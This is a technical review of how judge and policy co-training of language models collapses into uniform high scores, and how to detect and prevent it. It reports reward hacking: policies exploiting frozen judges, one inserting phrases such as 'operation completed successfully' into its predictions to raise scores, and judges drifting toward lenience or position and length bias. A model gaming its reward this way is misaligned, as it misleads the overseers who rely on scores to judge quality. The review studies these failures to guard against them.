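# Collapse in judge-policy co-training: how scores stop tracking quality, and how to detect, prevent and repair it

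## The training loop and the state it can collapse into

Judge-policy co-training is a family of methods that improve a language model with scores from another model, or from the same model in a second role. The policy is the model that writes the answers. The judge is the model or procedure that scores them, and its score is the reward, which training tries to increase. Much training of this kind keeps the judge fixed while the policy learns, but in co-training the source of the scores changes too. Co-training is attractive because it needs few or no human labels. However, it can settle into a state where almost every answer scores high regardless of its content, so the scores carry no information and training stalls or moves the policy in the wrong direction.

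Two methods use scores to update the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs to make the preferred answer to a prompt more probable relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares the scores of several answers to one prompt, called a rollout group, and makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. An answer's advantage measures how its score compares with the rest of its group. Both methods need scores that differ, because two answers with equal scores give no basis for choosing a preferred one for DPO, and in GRPO every answer has an advantage of zero when the whole group scores the same (a zero-variance group).

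### One round of the loop

The loop in its current form goes back to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The usual method at the time was to train a reward model on human preferences, freeze it, and then train the policy against it. Yuan and colleagues objected that human data limits such a system and that a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the policy. They used one model, Llama 2 70B, as both policy and reward model. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. Each later round went as follows.

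1. Sample answers. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training produced four answers to each.
2. Score them. The same model then read each answer together with a rubric, a written list of criteria, which awarded up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It scored every answer three times, and the average counted.
3. Update the policy. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores tied, in which case the pair was useless and went in the bin. DPO then ran on the pairs, 3,964 of them in the first round and 6,942 in the second.
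4. Update the judge. This needed no step of its own. The weights that answer are also the weights that judge, so DPO changed both at once, although no new examples of judging entered after the start.

The loop worked for the first few rounds. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 15.38% to 20.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers. Its judging also improved, with agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to the model getting better at following instructions in general, including instructions for judging. A fourth round raised the win rate only to 22.97%, and they expected the gains to run out.

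The same paper contains early hints of trouble. Average answer length more than doubled over the rounds, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Even before the loop began, so many of the initial judging examples had a score of 4 out of 5 that the team discarded some to keep the scores from bunching. The team left open the question of whether the policy could learn to game its own judge.

### Three arrangements

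Later work varies mainly in what changes along with the policy.

Many systems still use one model for both roles but explicitly train it to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) builds on the 2024 loop and trains the model as both actor and judge. *Sci-CoE* (2026) mixes problem-solving and verification samples in one training batch, so every update adjusts the shared weights for both tasks. Such designs are meant to let the two roles improve each other. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes the intended cycle, in which a better verifier filters out more wrong labels, cleaner labels make a better generator, and the better generator supplies better material for training the verifier.

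The loop can also reinforce errors. *Co-RL* (2026) traces this to the way each policy update directly alters the next round of supervision, so a model can reinforce its own predictions without becoming more correct. Its example is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which uses the majority answer among the model's own samples as the label. When the majority was wrong, training strengthened the wrong answer, and the labels became less accurate as the run went on.

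A looser coupling uses two models with separate weights. In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), each training step first updates the policy with GRPO and then trains a reward model to score a correct answer above a corrupted version of it. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates similarly, training the reward model on comparisons of the policy's outputs without new human labels. In *Co-RL*, two policies, a Qwen model and a Llama model, supervise each other. Their rewards continued to vary, and both models finished about 22 percentage points above TTRL on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Separate weights prevent a policy update from directly changing the judge, but the policy still influences the judge because the judge learns from what the policy writes.

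The remaining arrangement freezes the judge and trains a model to write the rubrics it uses. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses a small frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters and trains a rubric generator to write criteria for each question. The generator earns reward when its rubric widens the gap between the judge's scores for a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. The policy and the generator take turns training, 50 steps each. Some of the answer pairs come from the policy's own history, with recent answers treated as better than old ones, an assumption that fails when training has gone wrong. Unlike in fixed-judge training, the policy's reward changes as the rubrics change, even though the judge's weights stay the same. In the default version, the policy and the rubric generator are one model under two prompts, so *EVOLM* is also partly a one-model arrangement.

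### Why train the judge at all

The simpler reason is that labels are scarce. Automatic checks against a known answer work for arithmetic and code with tests, but much less well for advice, summaries or open research questions. Human annotation is expensive, and Yuan and colleagues say it may also limit the policy to human-level performance.

The other reason is that a fixed judge goes stale as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as distribution shift. The reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs but has to score the current policy's, which move further away with every update. Experiments support this. *V1* (2026) compared training a model to verify solutions it had just produced with training it to verify solutions the base model had written in advance. Fresh solutions gave better results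 on every benchmark. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes its labels from a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the policy. Without those updates, accuracy stayed nearly flat instead of climbing.

Hong and colleagues saw a worse outcome with a frozen reward model, even though it was given a reference answer with every candidate. In the run they plot, its rewards jumped to almost 1.0 around step 120 as accuracy on test problems dropped. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 38.5% before training to 24.8% after. With a reward model that continued to be trained, the same policy reached 42.7%.

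That is good evidence for updating a judge on answers that a rule-based checker has confirmed as correct, which is how the reward model in *Cooper* learned. This is grounding, which means tying the judge to evidence that the loop does not produce. The Llama policy already reached 42.2% with the rule-based checker alone as the reward.

The case for updating the judge is much weaker without grounding. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) uses a toy world with only 4,096 possible outputs, small enough to compute every policy's true quality exactly. Average quality was 1.59 with a judge that kept updating on the policy's outputs and 1.61 with a frozen judge, so the updates did not help. An experiment with tiny networks and no language cannot settle the question for large models, but it does rule out the idea that keeping a judge current is enough by itself.

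### The collapsed state

A loop has collapsed when both its scores are saturated, meaning high with almost no spread, and its judge's discrimination is close to zero. Discrimination is the judge's acceptance rate on correct answers minus its acceptance rate on wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts everything.

Both conditions are necessary, because either can hold without the other. Suppose a policy gives four answers to one prompt, of which A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. The judge scores each answer out of 10 and accepts any that scores 9 or higher.

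| Case | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated but informative | 9.2 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Spread out but uninformative | 9.5 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Collapsed | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

In the saturated but informative case, the scores look alarming, but every correct answer still outranks every wrong one. DPO would pair A with D, and GRPO would push the policy in the right direction. The spread-out case looks healthy even though the policy gets large updates that have nothing to do with correctness. Both signals are gone only in the collapsed case, and even then the policy may keep changing. If the method rescales scores by the spread within the group, as GRPO usually does, a meaningless difference of 0.1 becomes a full-sized update.

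Discrimination depends on the acceptance threshold. In the saturated but informative case, lowering the threshold to 8.5 makes the judge accept all four answers, so discrimination falls to zero even though the ranking is still perfect. For graded scores it therefore makes sense to measure the ranking too, commonly with the AUC, which is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one (0.5 is chance). Four answers are far too few for either measure, so a real estimate pools many prompts.

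*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a loop that came close to the collapsed state. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. Zhou kept a hidden anchor, a check against true answers that neither the judge nor the policy sees and that is never used as reward. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20, leaving a judge-truth gap (the share of answers accepted minus the share correct) of 0.735. Discrimination fell from 0.313 to 0.059 in the most conservative of three runs. Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low, so a gap this large reflects that setup and should not be expected in every loop.

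The learning signal also shrinks as the acceptance rate rises, because all the answers to a prompt pass more often. If verdicts on four answers to a prompt were independent, all four would pass in about 26% of groups at the starting rate and about 77% at the final rate.

### Four conditions that resemble it

Papers use the word "collapse" for several different things, and a flat, high reward curve fits more than one of them.

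Nearly all scores can be high because the policy really has reached the top of the scale. If nearly all its answers are correct, a good judge will score nearly all of them high. Comparing acceptance with accuracy helps less in this case. Zhou shows that the judge-truth gap equals the error rate times the share of wrong answers accepted, minus the accuracy times the share of correct answers rejected, so it can never exceed the policy's error rate. A judge that accepts everything cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones at any level of accuracy, but its gap is 0.80 when the policy is right 20% of the time and only 0.05 when the policy is right 95% of the time.

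In one of Zhou's high-accuracy controls, which allowed step-by-step reasoning and started at an accuracy of 0.836, the gap was only 0.086, yet after training the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. In another, on the factual questions of TruthfulQA, the policy started at 0.893 and the gap was −0.041, so the judge was slightly too strict. A small gap on a strong policy is therefore reassuring about the policy but shows little about the judge. Testing the judge requires wrong answers, including ones made for the purpose if the policy no longer produces enough.

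Exploitation of a fixed judge is harder to separate from the collapsed state, since it can produce the same acceptance and accuracy figures. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on GSM8K against judges whose weights never changed. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 68% of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's held-out answers at the start of training and 100% at the end, while the policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09. When the same recipe rewarded true correctness instead, the policy's accuracy ended at 0.32, so the damage came from the judge's scores. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 0.33. Exploitation is therefore a process that reaches the collapsed state in some runs and stops well short of it in others.

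A fixed judge gives the same verdicts if it is shown the policy's early answers again, but a judge in training can get worse at scoring them. Sarr checked this over every possible output in his toy world, where the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality ended at 0.45 for the co-trained judge and 0.72 for the frozen one. In a real loop, the judge can become more lenient while the policy's wrong answers also become more convincing. When Zhou tested the judge from before training, it accepted 89% of the new wrong answers, compared with 65% of the old ones. So most of the lost discrimination in that loop came from more convincing answers rather than a more lenient judge, even though judge and policy shared their weights.

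Exploitation can also be blatant. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict what a software environment will return, reports a policy that inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. The judge's scores rose even though the predictions did not improve.

The spread in scores also disappears when the policy's answers lose variety. If a policy writes the same answer four times, even a perfect judge has to give four equal scores, which may be low as well as high. In an extreme case, *Two is better than one* (2026) rewarded a model only for confidence in its own words, and the model ended up writing templates of about 100 tokens. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found a milder form in a loop that rewards agreement with the majority. The standard deviation of answer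 length shrank to between 400 and 650 tokens, while training on true labels kept it between 800 and 1,500. This narrowing came before the drop in the share of problems solved in several attempts.

This directly affects preference pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the chosen and rejected answers in a self-rewarding loop grew alike, with the difference in their scores shrinking ninefold over the rounds. An outside model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned those scores, so a lenient self-judge cannot explain the shrinkage. The size of a DPO update depends on the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, so the update goes to zero as the answers converge. The judge in such a run may still be able to tell good answers from bad ones when they differ. In Sarr's toy setup, though, the policy was close to deterministic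 by the third round and the judge was also drifting.

Model collapse is researchers' usual name for the degradation caused by training on generated text, and it can happen without a judge. When successive models train on text written by earlier ones, they tend to lose a little more of the rare words, unusual facts and minority styles with each generation, because every sample underrepresents the tails of the distribution it came from. A self-rewarding loop trains on its own output, so it is exposed to model collapse too. The harm appears when the model's text is compared with human writing, and it can continue while a separate judge still ranks answers correctly.

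## Choosing what the judge is trained on

Training a judge requires a way to tell good verdicts from bad ones. Known answers provide this where they exist, as they did for the reward model in *Cooper*. Without them, developers have rewarded judges for approval by a meta-judge (a model that grades verdicts), for consistency among the judge's own verdicts, or for agreement with other judges. Computing these rewards doesn't require knowing whether any of the answers are correct.

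A simple test of a training objective is to calculate how much reward a judge would earn by giving every answer 5 out of 5. If it would earn as much as a careful judge, nothing in the objective discourages collapse. The rubric generator's objective in *EVOLM* passes this test because the reward is the gap between two answers' scores, which is zero when every score is the same. Objectives for training the judge itself often fail this test.

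### Approval by a meta-judge

The best-documented case is *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. The team objected that the original self-rewarding loop trained the model to answer but never to judge. They expected the gains to run out quickly, or the policy to overfit its own reward. So they gave the model a third role, comparing its own judgments with each other, in addition to writing answers and scoring them.

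In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times on a five-point rubric. For each prompt, the answer whose scores varied most was used to train the judge. The meta-judge compared judgments of that answer in pairs and picked the more accurate one, seeing each pair in both orders to reduce any preference for position. These results gave each judgment an Elo rating, and the highest- and lowest-rated judgments became a preference pair for DPO. The judge was trained this way only in the first two rounds, and the last two trained the model on answers alone.

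The policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, did rise from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5%.

Meanwhile, the meta-judge became strongly biased toward higher scores and toward the judgment shown first. After one round of training, it preferred the judgment with the higher score in 97.68% of comparisons, up from 63.04% at the start. When two judgments gave the same score, it picked the one shown first 87.75% of the time, up from 47.79%. The reasoning in the judgments could therefore have had little effect on its choices.

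After two rounds, the judge had become more lenient. Its mean score for answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7. That model had not changed, so better answers cannot explain the rise.

This was possible because the meta-judge compared two judgments of the same answer, so it never had to decide whether one answer deserved a higher score than another. If the higher score always wins, a judge that gives 5 to everything can never lose. An accurate meta-judge would prevent this by preferring the lower score on weak answers, but here the meta-judge was the same model as the judge, and nothing outside the loop kept it accurate.

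A small calculation shows how strong the push can be. Suppose the judge gives some answer a 5 with probability 0.3 and otherwise a 4. Train it with DPO on pairs made of one judgment of each kind, and let the training reach its optimum. The result is

log-odds of a 5 afterwards = log-odds of a 5 before + (log-odds that the meta-judge prefers the 5) / β

where β is DPO's strength parameter, and a smaller β allows a larger move. The starting log-odds are ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. With β set to 1, a preference of 63.04% adds 0.53 and raises the probability of a 5 to about 0.42. A preference of 97.68% adds 3.74 and raises it to about 0.95. The content of the answer appears nowhere in the formula, so a bad answer gets the same push as a good one.

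The example shows only the direction of the effect. The team used a β of 0.1, which multiplies the added log-odds by ten. At the optimum, even the initial preference of 63.04% would then produce a 5 about 99% of the time. Their mean score of just over 4.7 suggests that training stopped well short of the optimum.

A lenient judge can also keep some of its ability to rank because, in the formula, adding the same amount to every answer's log-odds preserves their order. If a better answer starts with a 0.5 chance of a 5 and a weaker one with a 0.3 chance, the larger push raises those chances to 0.977 and 0.947. The better answer still leads, but the gap between their expected scores shrinks from 0.20 to 0.03. If the judge scores each answer eleven times and averages the scores, the two answers now tie about half the time, compared with 11% before the push.

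The measurements fit this account fairly well. The team tested the judge on about 170 pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had a clear preference, and separately against human rankings. Comparing the published figures with and without ties also shows how often the judge tied.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4 | Pairs the judge tied | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 51.5% | 17% | 63.2% |
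| After round 1 | 56.5% | 10% | 57.7% |
| After round 2 | 55.1% | 23% | 66.6% |
| After round 3 | 58.6% | 23% | 63.4% |
| After round 4 | 57.4% | 22% | 63.0% |

Agreement with GPT-4 clearly did not fall as the scores climbed. But it had little room to fall, since chance agreement is 50%, and with so few pairs each figure is uncertain by about four points. In another test, which used the answers the judge ranked best and worst out of seven, GPT-4 agreed with 61.7% of the judge's choices before the loop and 64.5% at the end. The loop without judge training ended at 64.4%, so on this measure two rounds of judge training left no lasting advantage. By then, that loop's judge tied on only about 5% of the GPT-4 pairs, although that share had varied a lot between rounds.

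The judge also started to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, even though the rubric asked for whole points. The team saw this as a benefit, since the fractions helped separate some answers near the top of the scale. But they also listed the drift towards high scores as a limitation that sped up saturation and made the judge worse at telling answers apart.

### Agreement with other judges

Rewarding the model for agreeing with other judges, instead of letting it grade itself, runs into a problem long known in the theory of paying human reviewers. Peer prediction is the study of how to reward honest reports when nobody can check them, as in restaurant reviews or when students grade each other. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes the field's oldest problem as the uninformative equilibrium, in which reviewers' reports do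 not depend on what they saw, yet no reviewer can do better by changing strategy alone. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) gives always submitting the same report as one example of such a strategy.

A numerical example from Shnayder and colleagues, adapted here to judges, illustrates the problem. Two judges examine each answer and privately lean towards accepting or rejecting it. They both lean towards accepting 40% of answers and rejecting 30%, and they differ on the remaining 30%. Each judge receives a reward of 1 when the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise.

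If both judges report honestly, they match 70% of the time and earn 0.70 on average. Honest reporting is an equilibrium because a judge that leans towards accepting should expect the other to accept with probability 0.73, and one that leans towards rejecting should expect the other to reject with probability 0.67. But if both accept everything, they match every time and earn 1. Neither gains by switching, so this is also an equilibrium, and it gives a higher average reward than honesty.

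Small changes to the payments do not help. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that covers two reviewers, one task and two possible reports. In that case, any payment rule that uses only the reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

Dasgupta and Ghosh got around this in 2013 by using several tasks. Their rule still gives a reward of 1 when two reviewers agree on a shared task. It then deducts 1 if the first reviewer's report on another task matches the second reviewer's report on a third. Matches between unrelated tasks show how often the reviewers would agree anyway, so the rule rewards only agreement beyond that level.

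In the example, honest judges match across unrelated answers with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505.

| Strategy of both judges | Pay for matching | Pay after deducting matches across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 0 |
| Accept the longer half of the answers | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The deduction removes the whole advantage of accepting everything, but it does not help against judges that respond to the wrong feature. Two judges that both go by length always agree on the same answer and agree only half the time on unrelated ones, so their reward is more than twice that of honest judges. Shnayder and colleagues discuss this weakness and credit Gao and coauthors with pointing out that reviewers who can coordinate on an unintended signal may score higher by doing so than by being honest. Language models trained on similar text probably share many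 such signals, and two copies of one model share all of them. Gao and coauthors suggest checking a random fraction of reports against the truth, which is a form of grounding. The rule also gives two judges that both reverse every verdict the same reward as two honest judges.

The rule needs a further change to handle scores from 1 to 5. Its simplest extension to more than two reports works only if seeing one signal makes every other signal less likely for the other reviewer. Neighbouring scores usually break this condition, because when one judge leans towards 4, its peer is more likely to give a 5. Shnayder and colleagues found that grades on a large online course platform broke it too. Their rule, Correlated Agreement, also counts two different reports as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. With enough tasks, it can estimate these pairs from the reports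 themselves. They prove that, if reviewers have no other signal to coordinate on, no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honest reporting and every uninformed strategy gives a strictly lower one.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A separate expert model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's reward is the increase in log-probability. As in the rule above, agreement that the expert could already predict adds almost nothing to the reward. A constant answer therefore scores poorly once the expert can predict it, but it could score well until then. The method scores answers to questions, so using it to score a judge's verdicts would be an extension.

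These theorems are about people who choose strategies, whereas training shifts a judge towards outputs that have earned reward. The payoffs still matter. Shnayder and colleagues point to simulations of learning agents in which honesty was much more stable under rules that rewarded it more than other strategies. A judge can drift into the constant strategy without deliberately choosing it, provided its reward rises as it drifts.

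### Consistency with the judge's own verdicts

Consistency objectives compare the judge with itself, so they have the same problem. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards judgments that stay stable across evaluation settings, including scoring single answers and comparing pairs, in its last training stage. On its own, this reward would be highest for a judge that gives every answer the same score and calls every pair a tie. That is a good reason to use it only as a last stage, as *FairJudge* does, on a judge that can already tell answers apart.

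*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) seeks consistent labels across a whole dataset. A model labels the examples, trains on some of those labels, and relabels the rest, so the labels gradually become easier to predict from one another. Labelling every example "correct" would make the labels perfectly predictable. The method also repairs contradictory labels, but this rules out labelling everything "correct" only where doing so would create a contradiction, such as when two different answers to one arithmetic problem are both labelled "correct".

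#### Pairwise comparisons in SERL

A judge that must name a winner cannot give both answers the same score. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of forced choice in its training loop. One Qwen3-8B model writes four answers to a prompt and then compares every pair four times. Each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The judge earns 1 for a verdict that agrees with the overall ranking, −1 for one that contradicts it, and 0 if the two answers have equal win rates.

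A judge that is forced to choose can still behave the same way every time, by always picking the second answer in each pair. If the four answers always appear in the same order, the fourth wins all its comparisons, the third loses only to the fourth, and so on. Every verdict fits the resulting ranking, so the judge earns a perfect score of 1 regardless of the answers' content.

Ou and colleagues close this gap by reversing the order in half of the comparisons. If a judge always picks the second answer, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so all four win rates are equal and every verdict gets 0. Without the reversal, the judge developed a preference for the second position, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.01%, compared with 59.90% for the full method and 52.37% for the untrained model.

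The reversal removes the reward for collapsing, but a judge that has already collapsed may be unable to recover. *SERL* trains both the judge and the policy with GRPO, so a judge whose verdicts all receive a reward of 0 learns nothing. The reversal therefore works best as protection for a judge that has not yet collapsed.

A judge can still earn full reward by following a rule that depends on the answers but not on their quality. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will pick the same one whichever order they appear in. Ou and colleagues guard against this by counting only comparisons between answers of similar length and giving shorter winners extra credit. This kept summaries around 600 tokens, whereas without it they grew past 1,000 within a few iterations. These measures would not stop a judge from favoring a confident tone or neat formatting.

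During training, the judge's average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6, which Ou and colleagues describe as 80% accuracy in global consistency. This measures how often the judge agrees with itself, not how often it is right. It also overstates the consistency, because each verdict helps create the ranking used to check it. With four answers and four comparisons per pair, a judge that chose at random would average a reward of about 0.29, ignoring the length adjustment.

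Training the judge helped over the short runs that Ou and colleagues tried. Without the judge's reward, the length-adjusted win rate was 54.50%. But they chart progress over only 48 steps, too few to show whether the judge would stay informative in a long run.

#### Penalising constant labels directly

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) encountered the constant solution in their objective and penalised it explicitly. A process reward model is a judge that checks a solution step by step, and theirs predicts where the first mistake occurs. It learns without labels from the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each batch contains about 13 solutions with proposed error positions. Qwen reads them in sequence and assigns a probability to every "correct" or "incorrect" mark, and higher probabilities give the process reward model a higher reward.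 The team trained this judge before using it on any policy, so this is not co-training, but the objective raises the same problem.

Scoring the solutions together lets the language model use earlier ones as examples, which usually makes its assessments more reliable. But after a dozen solutions marked as error-free, the model assigns a high probability to the same label for the next one, whatever its steps contain. The team found at least two constant labellings that scored too well. One marked every solution as entirely correct, and the other marked the first step of every solution as wrong.

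Their correction subtracts a penalty only when these two labels together account for more than 75% of a batch, with longer solutions counting slightly more. In a batch of 13 solutions with six steps each, the penalty is about 0.04 per solution in log-probability for ten such labels and about 0.49 for 13. The team tried several thresholds and found no significant difference in the results.

This safeguard covers only the constant verdicts that someone has already noticed. It would not penalize a judge that placed every first error at step two. The limit may also need adjusting as the policy improves. If 90% of a policy's solutions are correct, an accurate judge would exceed the limit and lose reward.

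The team therefore also rewarded the judge for entropy, that is, for keeping some probability on several possible error positions. They tried three strengths of this reward. With the weakest, the judge's entropy fell almost to zero by step 400, so it put nearly all its probability on one position in each prediction. That run also had the highest joint score of the three. The strongest reward left the predictions almost uniform. The team chose the middle strength by watching the training curves.

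With both safeguards, the trained judge beat the same language model used directly as a judge. On ProcessBench, a benchmark with human-checked error positions, F1 (a combined measure of accuracy on flawed and correct solutions) improved by between 8 points on grade-school problems and 14 on olympiad problems. So an objective with known constant solutions can still train a useful judge if someone finds and blocks those solutions. Researchers cannot use the objective's value to check that this has worked, because the value was highest in the run where the judge's predictions had collapsed.

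### Guarantees that self-rewarding converges

Some theorists argue that self-rewarding loops stabilise by themselves. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the most direct result of this kind in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. In their loop, the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model assigns to it, not a written verdict. Each round trains the model with a DPO-style loss on n pairs of its own answers.

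The proof tracks how confident the model is in its likeliest answer. A quantity called κ₀ measures the lack of confidence at the start, as the average of 1 divided by the probability of that answer. When κ₀ is large relative to n, a single round can fail with substantial probability, whatever the algorithm. Repeated rounds do better. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

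1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its likeliest answer on any prompt in any round. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the runner-up. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as the rounds go on, so a poor start soon stops mattering, and the remaining error falls as n grows. Fu and colleagues note that this matches the usual experience of quick early gains followed by a plateau.

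The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero throughout, that the model class contains the ideal solution to the training problem, and that the regularisation parameter is small relative to the sample size.

The most important assumption here is that γ is positive. Since the reward is the log-probability, γ is also the smallest difference in reward between the best answer and the next best. The theorem therefore assumes that the scores never become uniform, so it cannot show that a loop avoids uniform scores. Fu and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out, correctly, that exact ties are negligible in models with continuous parameters. But γ is in the denominator of the bound, so a tiny gap satisfies the assumption while making the bound too large to be useful.

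Long answers cause a similar problem with c. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With 5,000 pairs per round and a margin of 1, the bound on the share of failures exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem fits short answers much better than essays or long derivations.

The result also does not depend on true quality. Fu and colleagues call an answer optimal if it is the current model's likeliest answer, and they say that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. A model that gives 99% probability to a wrong answer on every prompt would count as a success, even though its answers would have lost nearly all their variety. The theorem is good evidence that this kind of loop can become stable and confident, but not that its answers will be right.

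*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats several label-free methods, including debate and the relabelling method described above, as ways of increasing the probability that the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of outputs together. Its main theorem links this probability to the truth by showing that self-improvement works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well. Experiments support this, since such methods have matched fine-tuning on true labels.

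On this account, consistency training draws out knowledge that the model already has. It can improve a judge if the pretrained model assigns a higher probability to the true set of labels than to a set in which every label is the same. Even a capable model can fail to meet this condition. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, the unpenalised score favoured giving every solution the same label.

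## Turning scores into policy updates

A judge's scores affect the policy only through the update rule. GRPO and DPO both learn from differences between scores, but their updates often stay the same size when those differences shrink. The policy can then keep making large updates based on differences that don't reflect quality.

### The GRPO advantage

In a rollout group of G answers, the advantage of answer i, with score rᵢ, is

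Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ is the mean of the group's scores, σ is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If all eight scores are the same, whether all 1s or all 5s, they contribute nothing to the update because each equals the mean. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can still change the policy. Without ε, the formula would give 0/0, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that implementations either add ε or skip the group.

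Such groups are common even when the scores are right. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, using an automatic checker to score the answers. Between 28% and 45% of the training signal disappeared this way, while loss and accuracy curves looked normal. Some methods make these groups produce an update again, for example by adding invented scores before normalising.

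The near-uniform case is more dangerous. The table gives the advantages for groups of eight, leaving out ε.

| Scores | σ | Advantages | Without dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 1s or eight 5s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven 5s and one 4.9 | 0.033 | 0.38 and −2.65 | 0.0125 and −0.0875 |
| Seven 5s and one 1 | 1.32 | 0.38 and −2.65 | 0.5 and −3.5 |

Dividing by σ removes the scale of the score differences, so a trivial difference and a huge one give nearly the same advantages. He et al. prove that the sum of a group's squared advantages is Gσ²/(σ + ε)², which goes to zero as σ does. In practice, though, the update stays near full strength until the scores tie, when it vanishes. If ε is 0.0001, the group with the 4.9 keeps 99.4% of the full sum, and σ has to fall to 0.0001 before the sum drops to a quarter.

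In a group of two, normalisation always gives the better answer 1 and the worse one −1. *GradAlign* (2026) uses a policy with three possible answers to show that this can change the direction of training as well as its speed. Suppose the three answers are equally likely and score 5, 4.9 and 1. The quickest way to raise the average score is to raise the probability of the 4.9 answer almost as much as that of the 5. With normalised pairs, the 4.9 answer gains as much when paired with the 1 as it loses when paired with the 5, so on average its probability does not change.

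### Noise at full strength

A judge that scores the same answer twice often gives two different scores. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models each score as the answer's true reward plus independent random noise. Under this model, if an answer in a group of eight is truly one standard deviation better than the group's average, its advantage has the wrong sign 14% of the time when the noise is as large as the true spread, 36% when it is three times as large, and 46% when it is ten times as large. Most answers are closer to the average than this one, so their advantages have the wrong sign more often.

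As a run approaches uniform scores, the true spread shrinks while the noise may stay the same or grow. The advantages keep their usual size, so the size of the update does not reveal the loss of signal.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in agents trained for open-ended tasks such as travel planning. As the policy improved, its answers became more alike and the judge's scores fell in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. The researchers scored one group of answers repeatedly and found that the noise was about as large as the spread within the group. If the noise is independent of real differences in quality, the observed variance is the sum of the variances from both, so an observed spread no larger than the noise leaves no room for real differences. After GRPO training, the agent's average win rate on travel planning was 16.4%, the same as before.

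*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation and calls it "illusory advantage". Reward models gave nearly identical scores to the images in a group, and normalisation magnified the small differences. The generator then over-optimised for those differences and ended up exploiting the reward.

### Leaving out the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by σ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats this as the difference that matters between the two methods, since both subtract the mean. In the last column of the table, the group containing a 1 now produces an update 40 times as large as the group containing a 4.9. Noise can still give an answer's advantage the wrong sign, but a group with nearly uniform scores no longer has as much influence as an informative one.

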